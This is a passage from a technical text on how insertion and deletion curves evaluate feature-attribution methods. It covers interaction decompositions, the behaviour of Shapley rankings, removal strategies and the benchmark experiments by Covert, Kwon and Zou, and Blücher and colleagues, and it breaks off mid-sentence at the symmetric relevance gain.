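The area under an insertion or deletion curve depends on the model only through the value function v, so we can work out which rankings score well for a given v. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, did this with a formula that separates the effects features have alone from those they have in combination. They wrote about regression models, which output quantities such as house prices, but their formula holds for any v.

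### When an interaction starts to count

The main effect of feature 1 is the change in output when it is the only feature present: Δ₁ = v({1}) − v(∅). The interaction between features 1 and 2 is whatever the pair adds beyond the two main effects: Δ₁₂ = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). For a set U of any size, the general formula is

Δ_U = Σ (−1)^(|U| − |V|) v(V), summed over all subsets V of U.

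When both inputs are 1 and removed features are replaced with 0, the product x₁x₂ has two main effects of 0 and an interaction of 1. For max(x₁, x₂), both main effects are 1 and the interaction is −1, because either feature alone already gives the full output. A positive interaction means that the features depend on each other, and a negative one means that their effects overlap.

Adding these effects back together recovers the value function: v(S) is the sum of Δ_U over all the sets U that lie inside S. The insertion curve has height v(Tₖ) after k steps, so Δ_U contributes to that height only if every member of U is among the top k features. Let last(U) be the position of U's lowest-ranked member. Then Δ_U contributes to the points from k = last(U) to k = d, and the heights add up to

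v(T₀) + v(T₁) + … + v(T_d) = Σ (d − last(U) + 1) Δ_U, summed over all sets U, with last(∅) = 0.

This sum differs from the insertion AUC only in its scale and in how it treats the two end points, which are the same for every ranking. The better of two rankings is therefore always the same under both measures.

An insertion ranking scores well under the formula if it puts features with large main effects first, because each step down the ranking removes a feature's effect from one more point on the curve. All members of a positive interaction should come early, because the gain begins only when the last one is inserted. At least one member of a negative interaction should come late, to delay the loss.

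Deletion removes an interaction as soon as it removes any one of its members. If first(U) is the position of U's highest-ranked member, with first(∅) set to d + 1, the heights of the deletion curve add up to Σ first(U) Δ_U. A low sum is better, so it is enough to rank one member of a positive interaction highly. For the product x₁x₂, insertion depends only on the lower-ranked feature and deletion only on the higher-ranked one, while for max(x₁, x₂) the reverse holds.

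### A three-feature case in which the Shapley order loses

Hama and colleagues use the formula to show that ranking features by their Shapley values does not always give the best insertion score. Suppose a model has three features, two measures of blood sugar and a patient's age, with main effects of 3, 2 and 1. The two blood sugar measures overlap, with an interaction of −1.5, and there are no other interactions. v(∅) is set to zero, since it adds the same amount to every ranking's total.

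The Shapley value divides an interaction equally among the features involved. Features 1 and 2 each lose 0.75, so the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, which gives the order 1, 2, 3. The table shows the curves for all six orders.

| Order | Insertion outputs | Insertion sum (higher is better) | Deletion outputs | Deletion sum (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
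| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 | 4.5, 3, 1, 0 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 11.5 | 4.5, 3, 2, 0 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 3.5, 4.5 | 10 | 4.5, 4, 1, 0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0, 2, 3, 4.5 | 9.5 | 4.5, 4, 3, 0 | 11.5 | −2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 4, 4.5 | 9.5 | 4.5, 3.5, 2, 0 | 10 | −0.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 3, 4.5 | 8.5 | 4.5, 3.5, 3, 0 | 11 | −2.5 |

The order 1, 3, 2 has the highest insertion sum, 11.5, compared with 11 for the Shapley order. Once feature 1 is present, feature 2 adds only 0.5, while feature 3 adds 1. The Shapley value of feature 2 also counts the orders in which it enters before feature 1 and adds its full 2. With these main effects, the two measures disagree in the same way for any interaction between −2 and −1. Hama and colleagues consider neither measure mistaken. The Shapley value averages a feature's contributions over many sets, while the curve uses one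 contribution per feature.

The Shapley order scores best on deletion in this example, so the two metrics have different best rankings even with the same removal strategy. Hama and colleagues suggest resolving such disagreements by combining the two areas, which amounts to subtracting the deletion sum from the insertion sum. In the combined score, each Δ_U has the weight d + 1 − first(U) − last(U). For a pair of features, this is the average of the two features' individual weights, so the combined score splits the interaction equally, as the Shapley value does. The Shapley order therefore maximises insertion minus deletion in any model without interactions among three or more features, if both metrics remove features in the same way.

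Larger interactions can break this rule, because only the positions of their first and last members matter. Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 have no effect except through a three-way interaction of size 3, and feature 4 has a main effect of 1.2. The Shapley values are 1, 1, 1 and 1.2, so ranking by Shapley value puts feature 4 first, and insertion minus deletion is 0.6. Moving feature 4 to second place raises the difference to 1.2.

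### What a random ranking scores

In a random order of d features, the last member of a set of size u comes on average at position u(d + 1)/(u + 1). Substituting this into the insertion formula gives an expected sum of

(d + 1) × Σ Δ_U / (|U| + 1).

In the three-feature case this is 4 × (6/2 − 1.5/3) = 10, which is also the average of the six insertion sums in the table.

Hama and colleagues compare each curve with a straight line between its end points, because a regression model's output need not be near zero at either end. If the model has no interactions, random rankings fall on this line on average. The average is below the line when interactions are positive and above it when they are negative. In the three-feature case, the line's heights add up to 9, so a random ranking scores 1 more than the line on average. An insertion curve above the line therefore does not show that the explanation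 ranks features better than chance.

The effect also appears in real data. Hama and colleagues trained a neural network on particle collision data from CERN to predict the combined mass of two electrons from 16 measurements. They then paired collisions at random and changed one collision in each pair into the other, one measurement at a time. Under random rankings, the insertion and deletion curves both lay above the line, by an average area of 3.8. The difference between the two areas was therefore close to zero, as it must be on average for random rankings, whatever the model's interactions.

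Zero is therefore a convenient reference point for insertion minus deletion. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier recognised a photograph of an albatross, and a heat map based on Integrated Gradients highlighted the bird's eye and beak. With black as the replacement, the deletion AUC was 0.270, which Hama and colleagues interpret to mean that the classifier stops recognising the albatross after losing about 27% of the pixels. The insertion AUC was only 0.201, so insertion minus deletion was negative. Because the deletion AUC of a ranking equals the insertion AUC of its reverse, inserting the pixels that the heat map ranked least important first would have given a better insertion score, 0.270. The difference was also negative with a white, an average or a blurred replacement. Neither AUC alone would have revealed the problem, though this is only one photograph.

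### When the Shapley order is the best one

In an additive model, Δ_U is zero whenever U has more than one member, and the Shapley values are the main effects. Ranking by Shapley value then gives the best insertion and deletion scores. Hama and colleagues prove that this ranking also gives the best insertion score for any strictly increasing function of an additive model, when each removed feature takes one fixed replacement value. Logistic regression is the best-known example. Its probabilities involve interactions of every order because the logistic function is curved, but they always increase with an additive score.

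If v(S) is an increasing function of the total contribution of the features in S, the k features with the largest contributions give the highest possible output for each k, so inserting features from largest contribution to smallest gives the highest insertion curve at every point. Shapley values rank the features in the same order, because replacing a feature with one that has a larger contribution raises v whatever other features are present. Integrated Gradients also gives this order if the function is differentiable. With only two features, the Shapley order gives the best insertion AUC for any model.

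Most models are not of this kind, and they may have no ranking that is best at every point. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that the ranking with the best AUC contains the best set of every size if the best sets are nested, meaning that each contains the one before. They are not nested if, for example, feature 1 has a main effect of 1, while features 2 and 3 have no main effects but an interaction of 3. The best single feature is then 1, but the best pair is 2 and 3. The order 2, 3, 1 gives insertion outputs of 0, 0, 3 and 4, for a total of 7, while starting with feature 1 gives 0, 1, 1 and 4, for a total of 6. The ranking with the best AUC therefore need not start with the most influential single feature, and in this example it starts with one that has no effect on its own.

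Shapley values alone cannot determine the best ranking, because two models can have the same Shapley values but different best insertion orders. The values 2.25, 1.25 and 1 from the earlier example also belong to an additive model with those main effects, but its best insertion order is 1, 2, 3, which differs from the best order in that example. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) extends this criticism to the Banzhaf value and other weighted averages of a feature's contributions. It shows that ranking features by such an average is equivalent to replacing the model with a linear one and finding the best ranking for the linear model.

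Even so, Shapley values may rank features well in practice. Hama and colleagues compared six attribution methods on the collision data and on a model of house prices in Bangalore. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had the best insertion score on both. For the houses, its average area above the line was 0.628, compared with 0.572 for Integrated Gradients, −0.020 for random rankings and −0.093 for plain gradients. On deletion for the houses, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method were nearly tied. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients have an advantage over plain gradients partly because they used the same replacement values as the metric, while plain gradients use none.

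These results describe v, including the model's behavior on unnatural inputs. For one randomly matched pair of collisions, the insertion area exceeded 150 because the model's output changed drastically on the artificial records created by mixing the two. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients scored very well because they correctly identified the measurements responsible, even though the effect might never occur with a real collision.

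### Different replacements, different winners

In a linear model with weights wᵢ and fixed replacement values rᵢ, the main effects are wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) and there are no interactions. Sorting features by these main effects gives the best ranking for both metrics, so the replacement values determine which attribution methods can score best. *Back to the Baseline* states two propositions of this kind, one for replacing features with zeros and one for adding noise to them.

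When deleted features are replaced with zeros, the main effects in a linear model are wᵢxᵢ. Four methods rank the features by these effects: Gradient × Input (each gradient multiplied by the feature's value), Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, occlusion, and RISE. All four get the lowest possible deletion AUC. The printed proof drops a minus sign, but its conclusion is correct.

The second proposition concerns a procedure that adds random noise, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, to each feature instead of replacing it. According to *Back to the Baseline*, the best methods are then Saliency, which scores each feature by its gradient, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. In a linear model, both give feature i the score wᵢ, its weight. But the proof has the order reversed. The noise averages 1/2, so adding it to feature i changes the expected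 output by wᵢ/2, which raises it when wᵢ is positive. Deletion rewards a low output, so the best order starts with the smallest weights, including any negative ones.

The model f = 2a + b, with a = 1 and b = 3, is a counterexample to the proposition. Saliency ranks a first because its weight is larger. Adding noise to a and then to b gives expected outputs of 5, 6 and 6.5. Starting with b gives 5, 5.5 and 6.5, which is the lower curve. The proposition would be right if the noise ranged from −1 to 0, since starting with a would then give 5, 4 and 3.5, and starting with b 5, 4.5 and 3.5. If the noise averaged zero, every order would have the same expected score.

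The paper's main point still holds after this correction. When features are replaced with zeros, the best ranking depends on both the weights and the feature values, but when noise is added, it depends only on the weights and the sign of the average noise. In f = 2a + b, the best ranking puts b first with zeros and a first with noise between −1 and 0.

### Correlated features and the recovery of a prediction

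Under conditional removal, even a linear model can produce interactions, because each known feature changes what we expect the unknown ones to be. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, studied linear models whose inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with correlated features. They measured how well a ranking recovers the original prediction:

AUP = Σ | f(x) − v(Tₖ) |, summed over k = 1, …, d.

AUP is the area under the prediction recovery error curve, and lower is better. Unlike insertion AUC, it penalises an output that overshoots the original prediction. Features are added in order of the absolute value of their scores.

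One of their models is f = 0.5x₁ + x₂, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1 and the correlation is 0.6. At the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0, the prediction is 1. If we know only that x₁ = 2, we expect x₂ to be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the expected prediction is v({1}) = 1 + 1.2 = 2.2, an error of 1.2. If we know only that x₂ = 0, we expect x₁ to be 0, so v({2}) = 0, an error of 1. Feature 2 alone therefore gives the closer estimate of the prediction, but the Shapley values are 1.6 for feature 1 and −0.6 for feature 2, so feature 1 ranks first.

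Insertion AUC would score the Shapley order higher here, because 2.2 is greater than 0. With two features, the Shapley order can do worse on AUP only when its first feature overshoots the prediction. The failure therefore depends on both the correlation and how the metric scores overshooting. A user who wants to know which feature raised the output most might reasonably prefer the Shapley order, but one who wants to reproduce the prediction from few features should not.

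Kwon and Zou mapped the inputs for which the Shapley order fails, using two such models and correlations of 0.2 and 0.6. The order failed for some inputs in all four cases, and failures became more common as the correlation rose. With 100 equally correlated features, they compared the Shapley value with two simpler scores, one based on including a single feature and the other on removing one. The Shapley order recovered the prediction faster than the inclusion order but more slowly than the removal order, and this disadvantage was greater at the higher correlation.

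Removing one feature at a time is not a good general solution, however, because in this setting its scores are the hardest to estimate accurately. Kwon and Zou propose a compromise called WeightedSHAP. Let Cⱼ(i) be the average contribution of feature i when it joins j − 1 other features. WeightedSHAP gives the feature the score

w₁C₁(i) + w₂C₂(i) + … + w_d C_d(i),

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The Shapley value is the special case in which every weight is 1/d. Including one feature puts all the weight on C₁, and removing one puts it all on C_d. WeightedSHAP tries a list of weightings and keeps the one that does best on a metric chosen by the user. In the example with 100 features and a correlation of 0.6, its AUP was 0.77, compared with 1.49 for removing one feature and 1.65 for the Shapley value.

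Because the list includes the Shapley weighting, WeightedSHAP can't do worse than the Shapley value on the metric used to choose the weights. Its lower AUP is therefore weak evidence that it gives a better account of the model. Kwon and Zou also measured how accurately the selected features predict the true outcome, which they had not used to choose the weights. On an aerofoil dataset, the first 10 features in the WeightedSHAP order gave a mean squared error of 0.53, which the Shapley order never reached. This is better evidence, although recovering a model's predictions and predicting the outcome are closely related tasks.

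With this improvement, users can no longer read the scores as shares of the prediction, because WeightedSHAP scores need not add up to the difference between the prediction and v(∅). The curves do not measure this loss. Kwon and Zou consider the property unnecessary, since multiplying every score by a constant destroys it without changing the ranking. That is reasonable if a user only wants a ranking, but not if they want to know how much each feature contributed.

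### The curve as remaining uncertainty

Covert and colleagues show that conditional removal can also give the curves a statistical meaning. It requires an ideal classifier, one that outputs the true probability of each label given the full input. It also requires the curve to track log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. Conditional removal then turns the model's output into the true probability of each label given only the features in S. Averaged over the data, the log loss is

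E[ −log p(Y | X_S) ] = H(Y | X_S) = H(Y) − I(Y; X_S).

The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the label is before we know any features. H(Y | X_S) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the features in S, and the mutual information I(Y; X_S) is the difference between the two. If all inputs share one ranking, the average loss during insertion starts at H(Y) and falls as each feature adds information about the label. During deletion, the loss rises as that information is removed.

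Suppose the label is the result of a fair coin toss, which has one bit of uncertainty. If two features both record the result, the average loss with zero, one and two features inserted is 1, 0 and 0 bits, because the second feature adds nothing new. If the label instead records whether two separate coins landed differently, and each feature records one coin, the loss is 1, 1 and 0 bits, because neither coin is informative alone. With v as the negative loss, the interaction is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second. The overlaps in the AUC formula thus correspond to repeated information, and the combinations correspond to complementary information.

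Real models do not meet these conditions. Covert and colleagues call their assumption of an ideal model "optimistic". If the model's probabilities are wrong, the average log loss equals the remaining uncertainty plus a penalty for the errors (the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities). The loss can then rise during deletion either because deletion removed information or because the model handles partial inputs badly, and the curve does not separate these two causes. The problem is worse for overconfident models, since log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes.

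One variant avoids this assumption by using a loss that compares the model's output on partial inputs, not with the true label, but with its output on the full input. The curve then tracks how much information the features carry about that output. Covert and colleagues prove that this holds for any classifier, ideal or not, as long as removal is conditional. This information is more relevant to faithfulness than information about the true label.

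The other condition is conditional removal, which a surrogate model only approximates. Replacing removed features with zeros gives the correct conditional average only for a dataset where every feature always equals zero, and blurring them does not give it for any dataset. The standard deletion and insertion curves also plot probabilities, whose average is not an entropy. When each input has its own feature ranking, the average curve no longer describes a fixed set of features, and the choice of features can itself carry information about the label.

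Even if every condition held, the curve would not show how the model uses the features. In the earlier table with weights in both kilograms and pounds, one ideal classifier could use only the kilograms and another only the pounds. They would make the same predictions for every real person, so under conditional removal their curves would be identical for any ranking. A ranking that puts kilograms first would score equally well for both models, although one of them ignores that column.

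## The experiment that matched explanations to metrics

A formula shows which ranking a removal strategy favours in a linear model, but for neural networks researchers have to find out by experiment. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) compared versions of Integrated Gradients that used different reference images to explain an ImageNet classifier. It deleted the top-ranked pixels of 1,000 photographs, either by replacing them with mean values or by blurring them. The version with a blurred reference did especially well when the test also blurred the pixels. The paper raised the question of whether a random-noise reference would benefit in the same way from a test that used noise, but left that experiment for later.

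Covert and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in *Explaining by Removing*. They built many explanations from the same parts, then scored them all with metrics that differed only in how they removed features.

### Twenty-five explanations of handwritten digits

The main experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels. Covert and colleagues trained a 14-layer convolutional network and explained its loss on each digit, so a pixel gets a positive score if it helps the network to recognise the digit correctly. They used five removal strategies:

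- replacing pixels with zeros, which are black in these images;
- drawing random values, each equally likely (uniform);
- drawing each pixel separately from the values it takes across the dataset (product of marginals);
- copying all the missing pixels together from another digit (marginal);
- training a surrogate model.

They combined each strategy with the five summary techniques defined earlier. Only two of the 25 resulting methods corresponded to existing ones.

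They then ranked the pixels of 100 digits with each method and calculated insertion and deletion scores. Because the explanations concern the loss, the curves also track the loss, and the scores are read the opposite way from usual. A higher deletion score is better because removing important pixels should raise the loss, and a lower insertion score is better because inserting them should lower it. They calculated each score three times: replacing the removed pixels with zeros, using a surrogate model, and using a new model trained on digits with missing pixels. The table gives the results for the explanations based on Shapley values.

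| Removal strategy in the explanation | Insertion, zeros | Deletion, zeros | Insertion, surrogate | Deletion, surrogate | Insertion, new model | Deletion, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.134 | 10.286 | 0.100 | 0.466 | 0.054 | 0.690 |
| Uniform | 0.424 | 5.003 | 0.038 | 0.720 | 0.034 | 0.833 |
| Product of marginals | 0.224 | 5.611 | 0.027 | 0.888 | 0.024 | 1.060 |
| Marginal | 0.125 | 6.797 | 0.025 | 1.451 | 0.023 | 1.781 |
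| Surrogate | 0.347 | 4.443 | 0.014 | 3.151 | 0.015 | 3.728 |

When the metric used zeros, the explanation built with zeros had a deletion score of 10.286, against 4.443 for the one built with the surrogate. When the metric used the surrogate, the zeros explanation scored 0.466 and the surrogate explanation 3.151. The order of their insertion scores also reversed. In the deletion ranking, these two explanations swapped first and last place, while marginal removal stayed second, the product of marginals third and uniform values fourth.

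The advantage of matching is less clear for insertion with zeros, where the explanation built with zeros scored 0.134 and the marginal explanation scored about the same, 0.125.

### Why the two explanations change places

The black background probably explains much of the reversal. An explanation built with zeros gives every black pixel a score of zero. It therefore ranks the parts of the pen strokes that help the network's prediction first, then the whole background, then the parts of the strokes that hurt its prediction. A deletion test with zeros erases the helpful parts first. The loss then stays high while the test sets hundreds of background pixels to zero, which changes nothing because they were already black.

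The surrogate explanation can also rank background pixels highly. In a handwritten four, for example, the gap at the top distinguishes the digit from a nine. Overwriting that gap with black has no effect, so an explanation that ranks it first gains nothing from its early steps under the zeros metric. With a surrogate, removing the gap leaves the model without information about whether there is a stroke there. The digit could then be a nine, so the loss rises.

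The sizes of the losses suggest another problem with the zeros metric. A model that gave each of the ten digits a probability of 10% would have a loss of about 2.3, using natural logarithms. An average loss of 10.286 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 30,000 for the correct digit. The network is therefore confidently wrong about many of the damaged images, although one would expect it to become unsure as evidence disappears. The surrogate's deletion score of 3.151 is also above 2.3, but a sound model can produce such a score because the remaining pixels may really look like a different digit. The loss has no upper limit, so a few badly misclassified digits can also greatly raise an average over 100.

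The reversal also occurs with summary techniques other than Shapley values. The next table gives deletion scores for the zeros and surrogate explanations under all five techniques.

| Summary technique | Zeros metric, zeros explanation | Zeros metric, surrogate explanation | Surrogate metric, zeros explanation | Surrogate metric, surrogate explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 4.797 | 1.486 | 0.403 | 0.426 |
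| Include one feature | 8.356 | 3.239 | 0.638 | 1.059 |
| Mean when included | 9.508 | 2.913 | 0.325 | 1.716 |
| Banzhaf value | 5.636 | 1.943 | 0.296 | 0.864 |
| Shapley value | 10.286 | 4.443 | 0.466 | 3.151 |

In every row, the explanation that uses the same removal strategy as the metric scores better, although one difference is very small. The same is true of insertion, again with one near tie.

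However, sharing the metric's strategy does not guarantee the best overall score. Among the explanations that remove one pixel at a time, the marginal version scored 0.875 on deletion under the surrogate metric, about twice the surrogate version's score. A surrogate can usually infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, so removing one pixel barely changes the loss. Covert and colleagues found that the resulting heat map was mostly noise. They conclude that removing features one at a time, though much more common than including them one at a time, can be poorly suited to conditional removal when features are strongly correlated.

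The mean when included, with removed features set to zero, is the method RISE uses, applied here to the loss. It had the second-highest deletion score of all 25 methods under the zeros metric and one of the lowest under the surrogate metric. This matters for the original evaluation of RISE, because Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test removed pixels in the same way as the explanation they were proposing, by setting them to zero.

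Covert and colleagues expect similar biases in other metrics. Sensitivity-n should favour methods such as occlusion and RISE because it replaces features with zeros. ROAR retrains the model, so it should favour explanations that account for retraining. Covert and colleagues did not test either prediction.

### Why Shapley values scored well

Under both the zeros and the surrogate metric, the Shapley value with the matching removal strategy had the best deletion score and the best or close to the best insertion score. Covert and colleagues attribute this to a shared treatment of set sizes. An insertion or deletion curve uses one set of features of each size, and the Shapley value gives each size the same total weight.

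The other summary techniques concentrate on particular set sizes. Removing or including one feature uses only the largest or the smallest sets. The Banzhaf value concentrates on medium-sized sets, because the great majority of sets contain about half the features. With 784 pixels, more than 99% of its weight falls on sets containing 350 to 433 of the other pixels. Covert and colleagues plotted insertion curves for one digit and stopped them at 200 pixels because the loss was already near zero. Rankings can therefore differ most at sizes that get almost no weight in the Banzhaf value.

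This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, for example by limiting the curves to medium-sized sets. Estimation error may also have lowered the Banzhaf scores. The Banzhaf value and the mean when included would rank the pixels identically if both were calculated exactly from the same distribution of sets. Yet with zeros in both the explanation and the metric, their deletion scores were 5.636 and 9.508. The difference must come from how the sets were chosen or from errors in the estimates.

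An exception to the Shapley value's success was insertion under the new model, where the surrogate explanation that included one feature at a time scored best, at 0.011 compared with 0.015 for the Shapley value. Insertion gives the most credit for features that have a large effect on their own, which this technique measures. On deletion, the technique scored only 1.189, compared with 3.728 for the Shapley value.

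### The new model and what it measures

The third evaluation's results were close to those of the surrogate metric, although it looks more neutral because none of the explanations used the new model. Among the Shapley explanations, the surrogate version again did best, with a deletion score of 3.728, and the zeros version did worst, with 0.690.

Covert and colleagues explain this by comparing what the two models learn. Ideally, the surrogate gives the conditional average of the original classifier's output, E[f(X) | X_S], while the new model, which learns from the true labels, gives p(Y | X_S). If the original classifier outputs the true probabilities, the two are equal. The third evaluation rules out the possibility that the surrogate succeeded because the explanation and the metric shared a single network's errors, but it still favours explanations based on conditional removal.

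According to Covert and colleagues, it also measures the information content of the selected pixels, rather than faithfulness to how the original model makes its predictions. Suppose the original classifier recognised fours by their long vertical stroke and ignored the gap at the top. The new model could still use the gap to tell fours from nines, so an explanation that ranked the gap highly would get a good score even though the original classifier did not use it.

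Of the three evaluations, only the one that sets pixels to zero runs the original classifier on the altered images. It measures that classifier's behaviour directly, but on inputs where the behaviour may be unreliable. The surrogate avoids such inputs, but it describes what can be predicted about the classifier's output from the visible pixels, which may not be how the classifier calculates that output.

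The third evaluation is flawed even as a measure of information. The explanations were calculated from the loss on the true label, so the choice of pixels can reveal that label, a problem known as leakage. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation calculated from the true label can make a fraction of the features predict that label better than all of them together, by hiding features that support other labels. If a badly written four has a stroke that makes it look like a nine, such an explanation can rank the stroke last, and the digit will look more like a four during insertion than when complete. A low insertion loss can therefore overstate how much information the chosen pixels contain.

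The census experiment described earlier supports the argument that the surrogate and the new model approximate the same quantity. The surrogate learned from the original model's outputs and the separately trained models learned from the labels, but Covert and colleagues found that the two approaches led to similar explanations.

The census data were a fairly easy case, however. Drawing the missing features separately or together gave nearly identical explanations, so either the features were only weakly related or the model made little use of their relationships. In either case, marginal and conditional removal must give similar results. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are much more strongly related, so the results of the removal strategies can differ more. The census experiment also had no insertion or deletion test, so it cannot show whether matching explanations score better on the metrics.

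### What crossing the choices establishes

The MNIST experiment is strong because it keeps the digits, the classifier and the explanations the same while changing the metric's removal strategy. An explanation's faithfulness to the classifier, however we define it, doesn't depend on how someone scores the explanation. The zeros and surrogate metrics rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so at most one of them can be ranking by faithfulness.

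The experiment does not show which metric is wrong. Covert and colleagues treat the bias as mutual, with each metric favouring its own kind of explanation. But perhaps explanations that use zeros are worse on MNIST because they cannot assign importance to the background, and the zeros metric does not detect this because it is also insensitive to the background. The scores are consistent with both interpretations, and using the new model does not settle the question because it also approximates conditional removal.

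The experiment also tested explanations with five removal strategies, but none of its metrics used uniform values, the product of marginals or marginal removal. We therefore do not know from this experiment whether a metric with marginal removal would favour marginal explanations. *Back to the Baseline* reports that Blücher and colleagues later found that the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the metric's removal strategy. The MNIST experiment also left out gradient-based methods, many of which do not remove features and so have no removal strategy to match.

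Using MNIST limits how far the results generalise. Zero is the normal background value in these images, whereas a black patch in a photograph usually covers something up, so the size of the effect could be quite different for photographs. The experiment also used only one kind of network. The vision transformers that Jain and colleagues tested can leave patches out altogether, which might reduce the disagreement between metrics.

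In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) extended half of the comparison to photographs. They explained ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette using KernelSHAP, handling removed pixels either by setting them to zero or by using a surrogate model. To score the explanations, they trained a separate model to reproduce the classifier's output from partial images, and measured how often that model's top class matched the classifier's original prediction. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

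| Explanation | CIFAR-10 deletion | CIFAR-10 insertion | Imagenette deletion | Imagenette insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP with zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP with a surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The surrogate version did better than the zeros version in all four comparisons, as the MNIST results suggested it would. Jethani and colleagues did not also run the test with zeros, so we can't tell from their results whether the ranking reverses for photographs. A shared removal strategy is not the only influence on the scores, however. Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps from a network's gradients and removes no features, had a much better deletion score than either version of KernelSHAP on Imagenette, though it did worse on insertion.

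### Selecting genes for breast cancer

In the last experiment in *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues looked for the genes that best distinguish molecular subtypes of breast cancer, using data on 17,814 genes from 510 patients. To avoid overfitting, they worked with only 100 genes. They drew ten random sets of that size and kept the one that gave the best predictions, so that it would contain enough relevant genes. They then trained a logistic regression model and explained its loss over the whole dataset, using the same 25 combinations of removal strategy and summary technique as for MNIST.

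To score each explanation, they trained new models on its top gene, its top two genes, and so on up to its top 20, and averaged the losses. The surrogate with Shapley values did best overall, and the "mean when included" method did about as well. Replacing genes with uniform random values did poorly. So did including one gene at a time, possibly because it ignores how genes work in combination.

These results are good evidence that the surrogate helps choose a small set of genes for prediction, because the test is that task. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness. Training a new model for each set of genes approximates conditional removal, so the surrogate has the same advantage here as in the third MNIST evaluation. A gene can also improve the new models even if the original model gave it little weight, for example because the original relied on a closely related gene.

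Most of the explanations gave the highest importance to ESR1, a gene that earlier research had linked to breast cancer. Several other genes that the surrogate with Shapley values ranked highly also had known links to the disease. Covert and colleagues did not use such links to score the explanations, because associations are hard to verify from the literature.

The removal strategy seems to have mattered less here than it did for the digits. Shapley explanations that used different removal strategies correlated more strongly with each other than with explanations that used the same removal strategy but a different summary technique.

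## Benchmarks that vary how features are removed

The digit experiment used only three versions of the metric, on images whose background is naturally black. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ran a broader test on photographs (XAI is short for explainable AI). They ranked six attribution methods and a random ordering on 100 ImageNet images, and repeated the ranking under 40 removal set-ups. Each set-up combined one of two ResNet-50 networks, one of four patch sizes (from 25 to 5,000 patches per image) and one of five ways to fill a removed patch:

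- the mean colour of the dataset;
- pixels from a random training image;
- a single colour drawn from the photograph itself;
- simple inpainting, which continues the surrounding pixels into the gap;
- a diffusion model, which paints in realistic content.

Removing the most important patches first gave 17 different rankings of the methods across the 40 set-ups. Removing the least important first gave 23. A low area under the curve is better when the most important patches go first, and a high area is better when the least important go first. (One formula in the preprint has these labels the wrong way round, but the paper's diagram and later formulas have them right.)

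The next table shows how three of the methods ranked in four cases. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network one layer at a time and divides it among the inputs.

| Filling | Removed first | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | Most important | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Saliency |
| Training image | Least important | LRP | Saliency | Integrated Gradients |
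| Diffusion model | Most important | LRP | Saliency | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least important | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Saliency |

Integrated Gradients comes first twice and last twice. Blücher and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to promote a method can pick the set-up in which it does best.

### Removing patches at random

To compare the set-ups, Blücher and colleagues removed patches in random order and calculated the average area under the curve for the class that the network originally predicted. This random-order score, which they call the reference out-of-model-scope score, is high when the network still recognises the original class after losing random parts of the image. They take a high score as a sign that the network's outputs on the altered images are reliable. They track the original class rather than the most probable one because the filling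 can suggest a class of its own. For example, if pieces of a duck photograph cover a dog, the network may confidently predict "duck".

Filling patches with a diffusion model gave the highest random-order scores. Pixels from a training image did poorly because the pasted patches, though natural in themselves, contradict the rest of the picture. Plain patches misled the standard ResNet-50, but the ResNet-50 trained with heavy data augmentation still recognised photographs containing many of them. We therefore can't judge a removal strategy by how odd the image looks to us. The choice of filling typically changed the score by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the patches.

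The random-order score also predicted which set-ups would agree in their rankings. When the most important patches were removed first, set-ups with high scores all gave the same ranking. When the least important were removed first, rankings agreed most at medium scores. At low scores, the random ordering beat established attribution methods whichever patches were removed first.

This pattern is partly arithmetic. Suppose random removal gives an area of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect explanation can then lower the area by at most 0.2 when the most important patches are removed first, but could raise it by up to 0.8 when the least important are removed first. If random removal gives 0.7, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. When the area has little room to change, the methods' scores are close together, and small disturbances change their order. In the experiment, higher random-order scores went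 with wider gaps between the methods' curves when the most important patches were removed first (correlation 0.88) and narrower gaps when the least important were removed first (−0.92).

However, a high random-order score can mean that the network copes well with missing patches or that the filling leaves the evidence in place. A removal strategy that left the photograph unchanged would get the highest score of all. Vision transformers provide some independent evidence about the diffusion model, because they can leave patches out altogether. Blücher and colleagues found that filling the patches with the diffusion model gave such a transformer nearly the same random-order score as leaving them out, and similar internal activations. At least for that transformer, the diffusion model did not seem to score well simply by restoring what the test had removed.

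### Symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues propose combining both ends of the ranking in one score, the symmetric relevance gain:

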